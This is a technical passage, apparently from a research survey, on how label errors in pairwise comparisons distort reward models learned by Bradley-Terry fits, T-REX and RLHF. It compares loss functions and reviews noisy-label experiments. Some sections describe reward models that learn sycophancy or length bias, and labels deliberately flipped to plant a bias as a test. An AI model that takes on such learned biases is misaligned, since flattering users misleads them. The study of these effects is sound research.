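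Minimizing the number of wrong pairs, which machine learning researchers call the 0-1 loss, recovers A, B, C. That order disagrees with 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8 labels per robot, compared with 1.0 for B, A, C and at least 1.2 for the other four orders. When every flip rate is below ½, the true order agrees with the majority on each pair, so no other order can disagree with fewer labels. But the 0-1 loss doesn't change when a reward changes slightly, so gradient descent can't minimize it, and searching the possible orders directly soon becomes impractical as their number grows.

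The effect of the mistake depends on how far the policy moves towards the learned reward. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, and the reference policy chooses each a third of the time, so its average true reward is 3.67. Training on the fitted rewards with a penalty strength β of 1 raises this average to 4.28, because the policy mostly learns to avoid C. At a β of 0.25, the policy chooses B 77 per cent of the time and the average falls to 3.02, below its value before training.

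The link between fitted rewards and win totals is a property of the maximum-likelihood fit. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that for n items, a departure from the model of order 1/√n is enough to make a Bradley-Terry ranking differ from the win-total ranking. This can happen with spectral methods, which are central to the paper, but not with a maximum-likelihood fit under equal sampling. Spectral methods run a random walk that moves from losers to winners, and rank each item by how often the walk visits it. If the flip rate between A and C in the robot example drops to 25 per cent, B still has more wins than A (1.4 against 1.35), but the walk spends 49 per cent of its time at A and 44 per cent at B. At the original flip rates, the walk also ranks B first.

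### When some pairs are compared more often

If some pairs are compared more often than others, even uniform random error can make the learned reward reverse the order of two attempts. Suppose four attempts rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, the judge is always right, and software randomly swaps 15 per cent of the answers. The judge compares A with D, B with C, and C with D ten times as often as each of the other three pairs. The fitted rewards are then about 2.3 for A, 2.7 for B, 1.3 for C and 0 for D, which wrongly puts B above A.

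At this flip rate, fitting any pair on its own would give a reward gap of 1.73. A's reward depends mostly on its comparisons with D, which place it one such step above D. B's comparisons with C and C's comparisons with D each add a step, which would put B two steps above D. The less frequent comparisons reduce B's lead over D to about one and a half steps, which is still more than A's. Although 85 per cent of the direct comparisons between A and B favour A, there are too few of them to put A above B.

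If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels exactly, uneven sampling does no such damage. Han and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards then converge to the true ones as the number of attempts n grows, even if some pairs are compared far more often than others. The smallest probability of comparing a pair must stay well above (log n)²/n. Their bound on the error in the estimated reward gap between two attempts treats each comparison as a wire in an electrical network. If many short chains of comparisons connect the two attempts, the resistance between them is low and the fit estimates their gap precisely.

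In the example with four attempts, neither the flips nor the uneven sampling would reverse the order on its own. T-REX picks its pairs of trajectories at random, which comes close to equal sampling and so helps protect against a reversal. An observer who mainly compares neighbouring checkpoints, perhaps to avoid mixing very early and very late attempts, loses this protection.

### Errors near ties

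The robots' errors were damaging partly because they were as common between A and C as between A and B. A careless judge would rarely confuse the best attempt with the worst. Menon and colleagues define a class of errors that behave more like this, which they call boundary-consistent noise. It has to meet the following conditions:

- The flip rate depends on the pair only through a score that puts pairs in the same order as the error-free probability T. For attempts, this score can be the true reward gap.
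- Flips are most common when T is near ½ and become rarer, or at least no more common, as T moves towards 0 or 1.
- The flip rate for pairs that B should win, minus the rate for pairs that B should lose, must not rise with the score.

The last condition holds automatically if the flip rate doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Gap-dependent error, as defined here, meets all three.

A pair with a higher T then also has a higher P. If attempt A's true reward is higher than attempt B's, A's gap over any third attempt C is also larger than B's, so A wins against C at least as often as B does. A also wins most of its direct comparisons with B, so its win total must be higher. This argument relies on what Shah and Wainwright call *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires a better attempt to do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The robots violate it, because A beats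 C 60 per cent of the time while B beats C every time.

Suppose the true returns of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and the flip rate is 40 per cent at a gap of 1, 25 per cent at a gap of 2 and 10 per cent at a gap of 3. The average flip rate is 25 per cent, almost the same as for the robots, and the labels again reverse A and B 40 per cent of the time. But the win totals of A, B and C are 1.5, 1.15 and 0.35, so the logistic loss keeps the true order.

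If flips become more common as wins become clearer, a clear win can end up with a smaller majority than a narrow one. Menon and colleagues give the example of a flip rate equal to half of T, the true probability of winning. An attempt that should win 70 per cent of its comparisons then wins 56 per cent, and one that should win 90 per cent wins only 54 per cent.

They also tested boundary-consistent noise on images of handwritten digits. They trained models to tell sixes from sevens after flipping some of the training labels, mostly those of images near the boundary between the two classes. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, a regularised least-squares model still classified 94.5 per cent of the test images correctly. With 44.6 per cent flipped, its accuracy fell to 68.7 per cent, while the Isotron, an algorithm that estimates the curve linking scores to probabilities instead of assuming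 one, reached 80.9 per cent. At lower flip rates, the two methods performed about equally well. The experiment used single images instead of comparisons, but it shows how many wrong labels a simple model can tolerate when the errors fall mostly on hard cases.

A learner's fluctuations only partly meet this condition, because the chance that they reverse the order of two attempts also depends on how far apart in time the attempts are and, if one skill fluctuates more than the others, on which skill made one attempt better.

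### Symmetric losses under constant flip rates

Instead of relying on the errors to be harmless, the observer can change the loss. Let g be the predicted gap in favour of the attempt that an error-free judge chose. A *symmetric loss* ℓ satisfies ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = K for some constant K and every g. At flip rate N, the expected loss on the pair is

(1 − N)·ℓ(g) + N·ℓ(−g) = (1 − 2N)·ℓ(g) + N·K.

If N is the same for every pair, the errors multiply the total loss by a positive constant and add another constant. So if one reward function has a lower loss than another on error-free labels, it also has a lower loss on the noisy ones. This is true however the observer samples the pairs and however restricted the reward functions are. Haddad proves a version for labels on single items, such as whether each attempt succeeded, where the labels are flipped before the items are paired.

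There are several symmetric losses to choose from:

| Loss | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (or unhinged) | 1 − g | Keeps falling as the gap grows |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(g)) | Flattens out at 1 and 0 |
| Ramp | ½ − g/2, cut off at 1 and 0 | Flat once the gap reaches 1 in either direction |

The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because the sum of its values at g and −g grows with the size of the gap. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − g), is symmetric only for gaps between −1 and 1, although Haddad counts it as symmetric. Within that range the two values add up to 2, but at a gap of 3 they add up to 4.

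A symmetric loss solves the problem that Long and Servedio found for weighted sums of features. In the example with steps and brightness, the linear loss gives each feature a weight proportional to the better attempt's average lead on that feature, which is 5.75 for steps and 0.75 for brightness. These weights order all four comparisons correctly, and flipping every comparison with the same probability below ½ doesn't change their ratio.

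*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SymPO, a method for training policies that replaces the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one. The paper shows that if a learned reward orders all possible answers correctly, training on it with the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy improves the true expected reward, even if the learned reward has the wrong scale or spacing. This is because training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the learned reward, so better answers always gain relative to worse ones. The result assumes that the policy can freely adjust the probability of every answer. A robot that can reach a very good attempt only by risking a very bad one can't do this, so the spacing of its learned reward still matters.

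In one experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the value of the digit as the true reward. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and the researchers then flipped some of them at random. On new pairs, the networks identified the larger digit with the following accuracy:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
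| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Linear | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

Uniform flips don't make the logistic loss inconsistent here, so its decline must come from limited data. The networks were trained on the same pairs a hundred times and probably memorised many of the wrong labels. When a label contradicts a large predicted gap, a flat loss has only a small gradient, so the network is less likely to memorise that label. The linear loss is also symmetric but not flat, and it did much worse than the other two symmetric losses.

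The benefit was smaller for language models. On the Anthropic HH dataset, a judge model preferred a DPO-trained model's answers to reference answers 84.5 per cent of the time with the original labels and 79.6 per cent with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. With the sigmoid loss, these figures were 85.8 and 82.1 per cent.

Nishimori and colleagues also consider annotators who make more mistakes when the second answer is better. They argue that swapping the positions at random turns these errors into a constant flip rate. If the first answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and half the labels in the other 20 per cent are flipped, the overall rate is 10 per cent. But this averaging works only if an answer's position reveals nothing else about it, which is not true when position depends on timestamps. If the later attempt always comes first, the flips occur only in pairs where the later attempt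 is worse. In the example of the robot that began to spill, the later attempt spilled more in all of those pairs. Swapping positions does not remove this pattern, because it changes neither the attempts nor their labels.

### Symmetric losses when flip rates vary

If N differs between pairs, the formula for the expected loss still holds, but each pair has its own factor 1 − 2N, so the errors act like unequal weights on correct labels. For the hundred robots, the weight is 0.2 for the pairs (A, B) and (A, C), and 1 for (B, C).

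With these weights, the linear loss fails. Adding a penalty on squared rewards to keep them finite, the fitted rewards are proportional to

- 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for A,
- −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 for B,
- −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 for C.

B comes first again. These numbers are the win totals after subtracting their average and doubling, so with equal sampling the linear and logistic losses always produce the same order.

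The guarantee for symmetric losses in general is weaker. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015) proved a bound that Menon and colleagues restate. The reward fitted to noisy labels has an error-free loss at most 1/(1 − 2r) times the lowest error-free loss of any available reward function, where r is again the largest flip rate. If the best available function gets 5 per cent of pairs wrong and r is 0.4, choosing the function with the fewest wrong pairs on the noisy labels could give one that gets up to 25 per cent wrong on error-free labels.

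For the linear loss, the bound can be too loose to be informative. If the size of the robots' rewards is limited so that no gap can exceed 1, the best possible average loss on error-free labels is 0.33, and the bound allows up to 1.67. Giving every attempt the same reward has a loss of only 1, so even that satisfies the bound. The fitted reward has a loss of 0.50, well within the bound, but still puts the attempts in the wrong order.

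But the bound becomes exact when the lowest error-free loss is zero. The ramp loss reaches zero when every better attempt has a reward at least 1 higher, for example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Since a single reward function minimises the loss on all three pairs at once, how the errors weight the pairs doesn't matter. The sigmoid loss approaches zero as the rewards grow. Both losses therefore recover the order A, B, C from the robots' labels, as counting wrong pairs does, and both work with gradient descent. They would also remove the distortion from the mixture of learners in the previous section, where labels counted skill B backwards in a share q of comparisons. For any q below ½, the true weights agree with the majority on every pair, so these losses recover the ratio 1:1, where the logistic loss gives 1:(1 − 2q).

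Training may still end with the wrong order. For small gaps, the sigmoid loss is almost a straight line, so gradient descent from equal rewards starts out as it would with the linear loss and puts B ahead of A. As the gap between B and C widens, the loss on that pair flattens, and the gradient from A's majorities begins to dominate. In the robot example, A overtakes B only when the gap between B and C has reached about 2.7. Stopping early or limiting the size of the rewards could therefore leave B ahead. If training starts from a reward that already places A far below B, the loss is so flat that the order might never change.

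These examples also show a gap in a more general theorem. Nishimori and colleagues state that if every majority is right, any *classification-calibrated* loss recovers the true order. These are losses whose best score for a single pair always has the right sign, and they include the logistic and linear losses. The robot example meets the theorem's assumptions, yet the logistic loss puts B first. The proof assumes that the fitted reward difference has the right sign for each pair, but a loss guarantees this only if reward differences can match the best scores for all pairs at once. This is possible for the logistic loss when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and for the ramp loss whenever the majorities agree with a single order. Nishimori and colleagues leave for future work the case where flip rates vary with the answers.

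### Low-noise conditions

Ranking research has identified other conditions under which simple losses recover the right order, usually called "low noise" conditions. The name is misleading because these conditions restrict how errors are distributed across pairs more than how many errors there are.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, found that many common ranking losses are inconsistent even under a low-noise condition. The condition requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C is at least the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. A margin here is the share of labels for the winner minus the share for the loser. They proved that a linear loss with a penalty on the size of the scores is consistent under this condition.

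If A has a margin of 0.2 over B, and B has a margin of 0.2 over C, the condition requires A to have a margin of at least 0.4 over C, or 70 per cent of the labels comparing the two. For the robots, the required margin would be 1.2, which is impossible because the margins cannot exceed 1. A judge who is always right also fails the condition, because all three margins are then 1 and the margin of A over C would have to be 2. The condition was designed for data in which preferences can carry weights, so that margins can exceed 1. For labels that only record a winner, it is sufficient but far stricter than necessary.

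The condition in Rajkumar and Agarwal's (2014) *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* fits timestamps better. It requires that whenever one item wins most of its comparisons with another, it also has the higher win total. They proved that under this condition, counting wins and fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood both recover the order, which agrees with the derivation above. Shah and Wainwright summarise the condition as requiring only that the better item win with probability at least ½ + γ, for some positive γ. This isn't enough, since the robots satisfy it with γ = 0.1 and both methods still put B first.

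Both conditions concern only the shares of labels, so an observer with data from enough learners can check them. But the observer can't tell from the labels alone whether the majorities match the true rewards. A majority that contradicts the win totals, such as A's 60 per cent against B, is at least a warning that the logistic loss and the pairwise majorities disagree.

The table below summarises which losses keep the true order, assuming unlimited data, a separate reward for every attempt, at least some comparisons of every pair, and training that finds the lowest loss. The linear loss, which includes a penalty on squared rewards, can fail under unequal sampling even when all the labels are correct, because an attempt gains reward just by winning more comparisons. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of features, uniform flips can also make the logistic loss fail, while the symmetric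 losses without a penalty give the same result as they would without flips.

| Errors in the labels | Logistic loss | Linear loss | Sigmoid or ramp loss | Counting wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, equal sampling | Keeps the order | Keeps the order | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
| Gap-dependent with rates below ½, equal sampling | Keeps the order | Keeps the order | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
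| Uniform, unequal sampling | Can fail | Can fail | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
| Systematic, all flip rates below ½ | Can fail | Can fail | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
| Some flip rates above ½ | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

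## Experiments with wrong orderings

Since 2019, several groups have learned rewards from comparisons they knew were partly wrong. Most then measured the performance of a policy trained on the reward, and only a few examined the reward itself.

### Swapped neighbours in Hopper

The paper that introduced T-REX includes three tests with wrong orderings. In the first, Brown and colleagues took nine attempts by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and sorted them by true return. They then swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list and trained T-REX on the reordered list, with nine runs for each level of error. T-REX still worked with up to about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, and its performance declined gradually beyond that.

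Nine attempts form 36 pairs, so 15 per cent means five or six wrong pairs. Under uniform random error, these could be any of the 36, but swapping neighbours mostly reverses attempts that are close in the ranking. A list that puts the worst attempt above the best also puts each of the other seven on the wrong side of at least one of them, so at least eight pairs, or 22 per cent, are wrong. At 15 per cent, the comparison of best and worst therefore always has the correct label. Neighbours in a ranking also tend to have similar returns, so the test is closer to gap-dependent error, which should do less harm in theory.

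The shuffled list is also still a single ordering, so the test says little about the compression that conflicting labels cause.

### Crowd rankings of Atari games

For the second test, Brown and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare videos of Atari games. Each game had 12 demonstrations. Workers saw two at a time and could pick the better one or answer "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and used the most common one, dropping the pair if the answers tied or "Not Sure" was most common. This left 54 to 59 of the 66 possible pairs in each game.

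| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | Score with true rankings | Score with crowd rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
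| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

With the crowd's rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The share of correct labels did not reliably predict which games those were. In Beam Rider, the workers got 34 comparisons right and 20 wrong, and the policy scored as well as with true rankings. In Enduro, they got 34 right and 24 wrong, and the policy scored almost nothing. Pong had far more accurate labels than Beam Rider, but its policy did worse than the best demonstration.

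Some of these differences have little to do with the labels. In Hero, training failed with true rankings too. In Pong, even the reward learned from true rankings was higher for long games without a clear winner, so that result was already fragile. In Q\*bert, the policy trained with true rankings found a way to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. It could therefore earn a high return even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. Brown and colleagues also report only the best of three training runs for each game, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

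The kind of mistake may matter as well as the number. Six workers are likely to agree on an obvious win and split on a close one, so majority voting removes many errors on close pairs but also discards many of those pairs. It doesn't remove mistakes that most workers share, such as judging a racing game by how smoothly the car drives. The published accuracy figures don't show which pairs the workers got wrong.

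### Timestamps in place of returns

The third test is the one described at the start, which ranks the PPO agent's locomotion attempts by timestamp instead of true return. The stages in the table differ in how good the demonstrations are, and the figures are distances travelled:

| Task | Best demonstration | True ranking | Time-based ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
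| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

Timestamps did better than true rankings in four of the eight settings and worse in the other four. The losses were about 30 per cent in two of the Hopper settings. In the second Ant setting, timestamps reduced the distance from 7.34 to 1.28, but the true ranking had already led to a policy far worse than the best demonstration. The timestamps made a failed reward slightly worse, which is little evidence of how they would affect a good one.

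The test was also favourable to timestamps. The agent learned with PPO on the true reward, and the goal in all three tasks was to move forward as fast as possible without falling, so it had little opportunity to improve overall while losing a separate skill. Brown and colleagues also used true returns to choose the demonstrations for each stage, taking the worst 9, 12, 18, 24 or 40, depending on the task. An observer with only timestamps couldn't make that selection.

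The results are averages over 25 trials, from five PPO runs with five attempts each. These runs show how much the policy training varies, but not how much the learned reward would vary with another learner's history, which is what matters for judging timestamps as a source of labels.

### Simulated teachers

T-REX learns from a fixed set of recordings. In most later experiments, a teacher compares segments while the policy is still training. The program fits a reward to the teacher's answers, trains the policy on that reward, and then shows the teacher new segments from the updated policy. An early mistake can therefore affect which segments the teacher sees later.

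*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for this setting with simulated teachers that make known errors. It has two locomotion tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The "mistake" teacher correctly compares the true returns of two segments, then flips the answer with probability 0.1, which produces uniform random error. The "stochastic" teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly on pairs with similar returns.

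The "myopic" teacher gives more weight to later steps in a segment, multiplying the reward of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a segment of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65 per cent of the weight. The teacher's errors are systematic because they all favour segments with higher rewards near the end.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with ten runs in each setting. Both learned fairly well from correct labels but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. Loss of scale alone wouldn't explain this, so with a limited number of labels the errors probably also made the learned reward rank some trajectories wrongly. An error rate of 10 per cent is low by human standards. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), which proposes a method without pairwise rankings, puts realistic disagreement among human labellers at about 25 per cent.

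Lee and colleagues don't list the myopic teacher among those that caused poor performance, but this is weak evidence about systematic error in general. In a steady walk, the end of a segment looks much like the beginning, so this teacher would usually agree with a perfect one. A reward function that scores one state at a time also can't easily represent a preference for good endings, though it could represent a preference for speed over steadiness, which is the kind of error that a lost skill produces.

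The benchmark also includes a teacher who answers "equal" when two segments have similar returns. On Quadruped, the hardest locomotion task, this teacher was more useful than a perfect one who always picked the better segment. Forcing a choice between nearly equal segments can apparently do harm even when the choice is right.

### Random and structured errors compared

Li and colleagues, whose formula for flip rates appeared earlier, carried out the most extensive comparison of random and structured errors in this setting. A scripted teacher compared segments by true return, and they then corrupted 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels. The main tasks were Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, in which an episode can earn at most 1,000 points. They used 1,000 comparisons for Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped, and ran each setting five times. Most of the results come from the algorithm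 introduced in *RIME* (2024), which tries to filter out wrong labels.

Besides uniform error, they tested eight structured kinds. The table gives the final returns at a rate of 40 per cent for uniform error and four of the others, with standard deviations over the five runs:

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with equal probability | 120 ± 104 | 308.5 ± 102 | 102 ± 25 |
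| Similar segments ("distance") | 360 ± 166 | 270 ± 161 | 89 ± 53 |
| Segments with very different joint torques ("magnitude") | 271 ± 221 | 114 ± 68 | 107 ± 56 |
| Segments with similar *predicted* returns ("margin") | 113 ± 125 | 2.2 ± 5.2 | 120 ± 93 |
| A mixture of distance and margin ("distance hybrid") | 170 ± 170 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 91 ± 46 |

Every row has the same overall error rate, but the outcomes range from no effect to total failure. In HalfCheetah, margin errors and the distance hybrid stopped the robot from learning at all, while uniform errors left it with a return of 308.5. But in Walker, margin errors were about as harmful as uniform errors, and the return was three times as high with errors on similar segments as with uniform errors.

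Across the three tasks and four error rates, structured errors gave a lower average return than uniform error in 65 of 96 comparisons. HalfCheetah accounts for 30 of the 65 and Walker for only 11. Li and colleagues emphasise the lowest rate, 10 per cent, at which structured errors gave the lower return in 83 per cent of comparisons.

Averages over five runs are imprecise, however. Using standard errors calculated from the published standard deviations, only 14 of the 96 differences exceed two standard errors, and with so few runs chance alone would produce about eight. But the large differences are more clustered than we would expect by chance. Structured errors were less harmful than uniform ones in five cases, all in Walker, and more harmful in nine, seven of them in HalfCheetah. The collapse in HalfCheetah under margin errors is more than six standard errors. The benefit of distance errors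 in Walker is 2.7 standard errors, which is less convincing among so many comparisons.

The hybrid errors combine two scores. For the combination of torque and margin, Li and colleagues tried several mixing weights and kept the "optimum" for each task and rate, presumably the most harmful one. Choosing the worst of several noisy averages makes an error look more harmful than it is.

Results on three robot-arm tasks also suggest that margin errors do more harm than uniform errors. In the button-pressing task, a 40 per cent rate of margin errors reduced the return to 68, compared with 1,238 for uniform errors. When the wrong labels fell on segments in which the robot's hand moved by very different amounts, the return was 2,907. Wrong labels tied to a visible feature were therefore much less harmful than random ones, at least for an algorithm with a filter. Li and colleagues suggest that the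 regular pattern makes the wrong labels easier to recognise.

### The same errors with other algorithms

The complete failure in HalfCheetah looks like a fact about margin errors until one compares algorithms. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with three methods that have no explicit defence against wrong labels. These are the returns in HalfCheetah at a rate of 40 per cent:

| Errors | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
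|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 308.5 ± 102 | 234 ± 145 | 296 ± 70 | 71 ± 87 |
| Margin | 2.2 ± 5.2 | 188 ± 158 | 211 ± 109 | 171 ± 101 |
| Distance hybrid | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 280 ± 206 | 240 ± 169 | 73 ± 95 |

PEBBLE and RUNE learned about as well from the distance hybrid as from uniform error, given the large spread in results. So the collapse came from combining these errors with RIME's filter, which screens labels by how far they depart from the current reward's prediction. Margin errors fall on pairs where that prediction is weak, so the wrong labels don't depart far from it. As the reward is trained on these labels, the filter may begin to reject correct ones instead.

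SURF, which creates additional labels from the learned reward, often had the lowest returns. Li and colleagues suspect that it copies the teacher's mistakes into the new labels. RUNE was the most stable of the four. In HalfCheetah, at least one other method did better than RIME in 94 per cent of the settings.

The hybrid of torque and margin errors remained harmful without the filter. With PEBBLE, it gave lower returns than uniform error in 11 of 12 settings on the three locomotion tasks, though several of the differences were tiny, such as 174 against 175 in Quadruped.

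### Close calls that the reward gets to define

Margin errors can be very harmful, even though errors near ties should be mild. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves a version of the second claim for policies trained directly on comparisons. If the probability of a flip falls as the true gap grows and always stays below one half, comparisons with large gaps keep almost their full influence.

Margin errors break both conditions, because they depend on the predicted gap and flip 100 per cent of the labels for pairs below the threshold. Early in training, the predicted gap may be small only because the reward has not yet learned what separates the two segments. Suppose the reward in the cup task already accounts for speed but not spilling. Two attempts at the same speed then have similar predicted returns, however much they differ in spilling, and margin errors would reverse the labels from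 which the reward could learn about spilling.

Distance errors are closer to the benign case, since similar segments usually earn similar returns. Li and colleagues also measured distance in a compressed encoding learned by a separate network, where similarity is a less reliable sign of similar returns. They found that errors based on this encoded distance were often harder to learn from, but not always. In Walker at an error rate of 30 per cent, however, the return was 663 with these errors, compared with 517 for plain distance errors and 363 for uniform errors.

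### A vision-language model as the teacher

All of these errors come from formulas. To get more natural errors, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text, to judge which of two images was closer to the goal. They did this for CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and Soccer, in which a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. They left out pairs for which a model answered that it was unsure. For comparison, they also trained on labels with the same rate of uniform error.

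| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model, in the first row, was wrong 45.8 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, yet the policy learned far more from its labels than from labels with uniform errors at the same rate. By the earlier formula, uniform errors at that rate multiply the number of labels needed by about 140. The model's errors did much less harm because most of them were in comparisons between images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. Its labels were mostly right when the angles clearly differed,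 and those labels matter most for learning the reward.

In the next two rows, at error rates of 7.0 and 0.8 per cent, the model's labels instead led to lower returns than uniform errors did. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one seed, so these differences may be due to random variation between training runs.

In Soccer, no policy completed the task with either kind of label. Some of the mistakes there were on pairs with a large true gap. In one, the ball was already in the goal, but the model classified it as out of view. An error like this also has a recognisable cause, so it resembles a lost skill more than a close call. But the task was too hard for any of the teachers, so the results can't show what such errors do to a reward.

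### Measuring the reward itself

A policy's return measures the learned reward only indirectly, because a policy can also fail when the reward is too weak relative to a penalty or when policy training goes badly. Predictive accuracy on new pairs can't replace return as a measure, since Tien and colleagues found that policies could fail even when trained on rewards that ordered almost every new pair correctly.

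Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, instead measured the gap between the predicted rewards for the two answers in a pair. He trained language reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a dataset of human preferences called HH-RLHF, after randomly swapping between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at a swap rate of 16.3 per cent for the smaller network and 32.6 per cent for the larger one. For small reward gaps, the factor of 1 − 2e predicts halving at 25 per cent, which lies between the two measured rates.

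Accuracy changed much less. With the smaller network, swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61 per cent until 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. This is the pattern expected from compression, which greatly reduces the scale but leaves the order mostly intact.

The reward shrank and also became more correlated with answer length. The correlation was 0.16 with correct labels and rose to 0.39 when Wu swapped half of them, which left the labels with no information about quality. Random labels don't favour long answers, but the network seems to fall back on length when it can't learn anything better from the labels. Even uniform error can therefore leave a systematic bias in the reward.

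Wu then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and scored the chosen answers with the model trained on unswapped labels. At a swap rate of 50 per cent, the choice was no better than random. But the corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of answers grew, so someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that the selection was working.

In a further test, Wu swapped the labels of either the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30 per cent with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. A simple calculation that assumes a single reward weight, normally distributed true gaps and a judge who is always right gives the opposite result. In that calculation, swapping the closest 30 per cent of pairs reduces the labelled winner's average lead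 by only 14 per cent. Swapping the clearest 30 per cent makes the average lead negative, so the fitted weight would have the wrong sign.

The definition of a close pair may again be the reason. HH-RLHF contains human choices but no true rewards, so the margins presumably come from a trained reward model. A small margin would then mark the pairs for which that model's predictions are least certain, as in Li and colleagues' margin errors. If those pairs have something in common, such as a type of question, swapping all of them is a systematic error even though the overall error rate is unchanged.

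*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and scored them on a benchmark where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random and 0.532 when all of them were, but it hardly changed with "systematic shift noise". These results are compatible with the view that systematic error is the more harmful kind, because the paper describes the shifts as calibration errors, meaning errors in how strongly a rater expresses a preference. A rater who exaggerates every preference makes a consistent error that doesn't favour any particular feature of the answers, whereas a lost skill does harm because the errors it causes share a feature.

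### Errors aimed at one feature

None of the experiments so far uses errors that target one skill. Li and colleagues' torque errors come closest, but they flip a label when two segments differ greatly in torque, regardless of which one uses more. The flipped labels will tend to favour low torque if better segments usually use more torque, but they will favour high torque as often as low if torque is unrelated to quality. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task, and the published returns don't show how much weight torque had in the learned reward.

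Studies of language models have used more targeted errors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers. In a second dataset, it flipped 4.17 per cent of the labels to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. These are systematic errors in the sense used here, planted at a known rate and in a known direction. But they were planted to test whether an algorithm could find them, not to measure how far they moved the reward.

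*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does report individual reward weights. It fitted a reward with one readable coefficient per quality to preferences from Gemma, a language model that judged answers by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet sycophancy received a positive coefficient. The judge's bias gave the coefficient the wrong sign, as the two-skill example predicted for a large enough share of bad labels. However, the bias was Gemma's own and was not planted at a set rate, so there is no known error rate to compare the coefficient with.

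Neural reward models have no readable coefficients, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures a feature's effect by changing only that feature. For example, it pads an answer with redundant phrases and checks how often the reward model and human judges prefer the padded version. It concludes that standard training magnifies small biases in the data. Even a slight bias can matter if it is consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that a reward model will absorb shifts in preference caused by raters' condition while they work. It considers a shift from 50 to 53 per cent, which under the Bradley-Terry model would add 0.12 to the reward gap of every affected pair.

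Robotics researchers have moved towards simulating teachers with more realistic mixtures of errors. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies five imperfections from B-Pref to every comparison at once, including short-sightedness, random flips and skipped pairs. The resulting reward models differ substantially from those trained without errors, but because the five imperfections are combined, nobody can tell in which direction each one shifted the reward.

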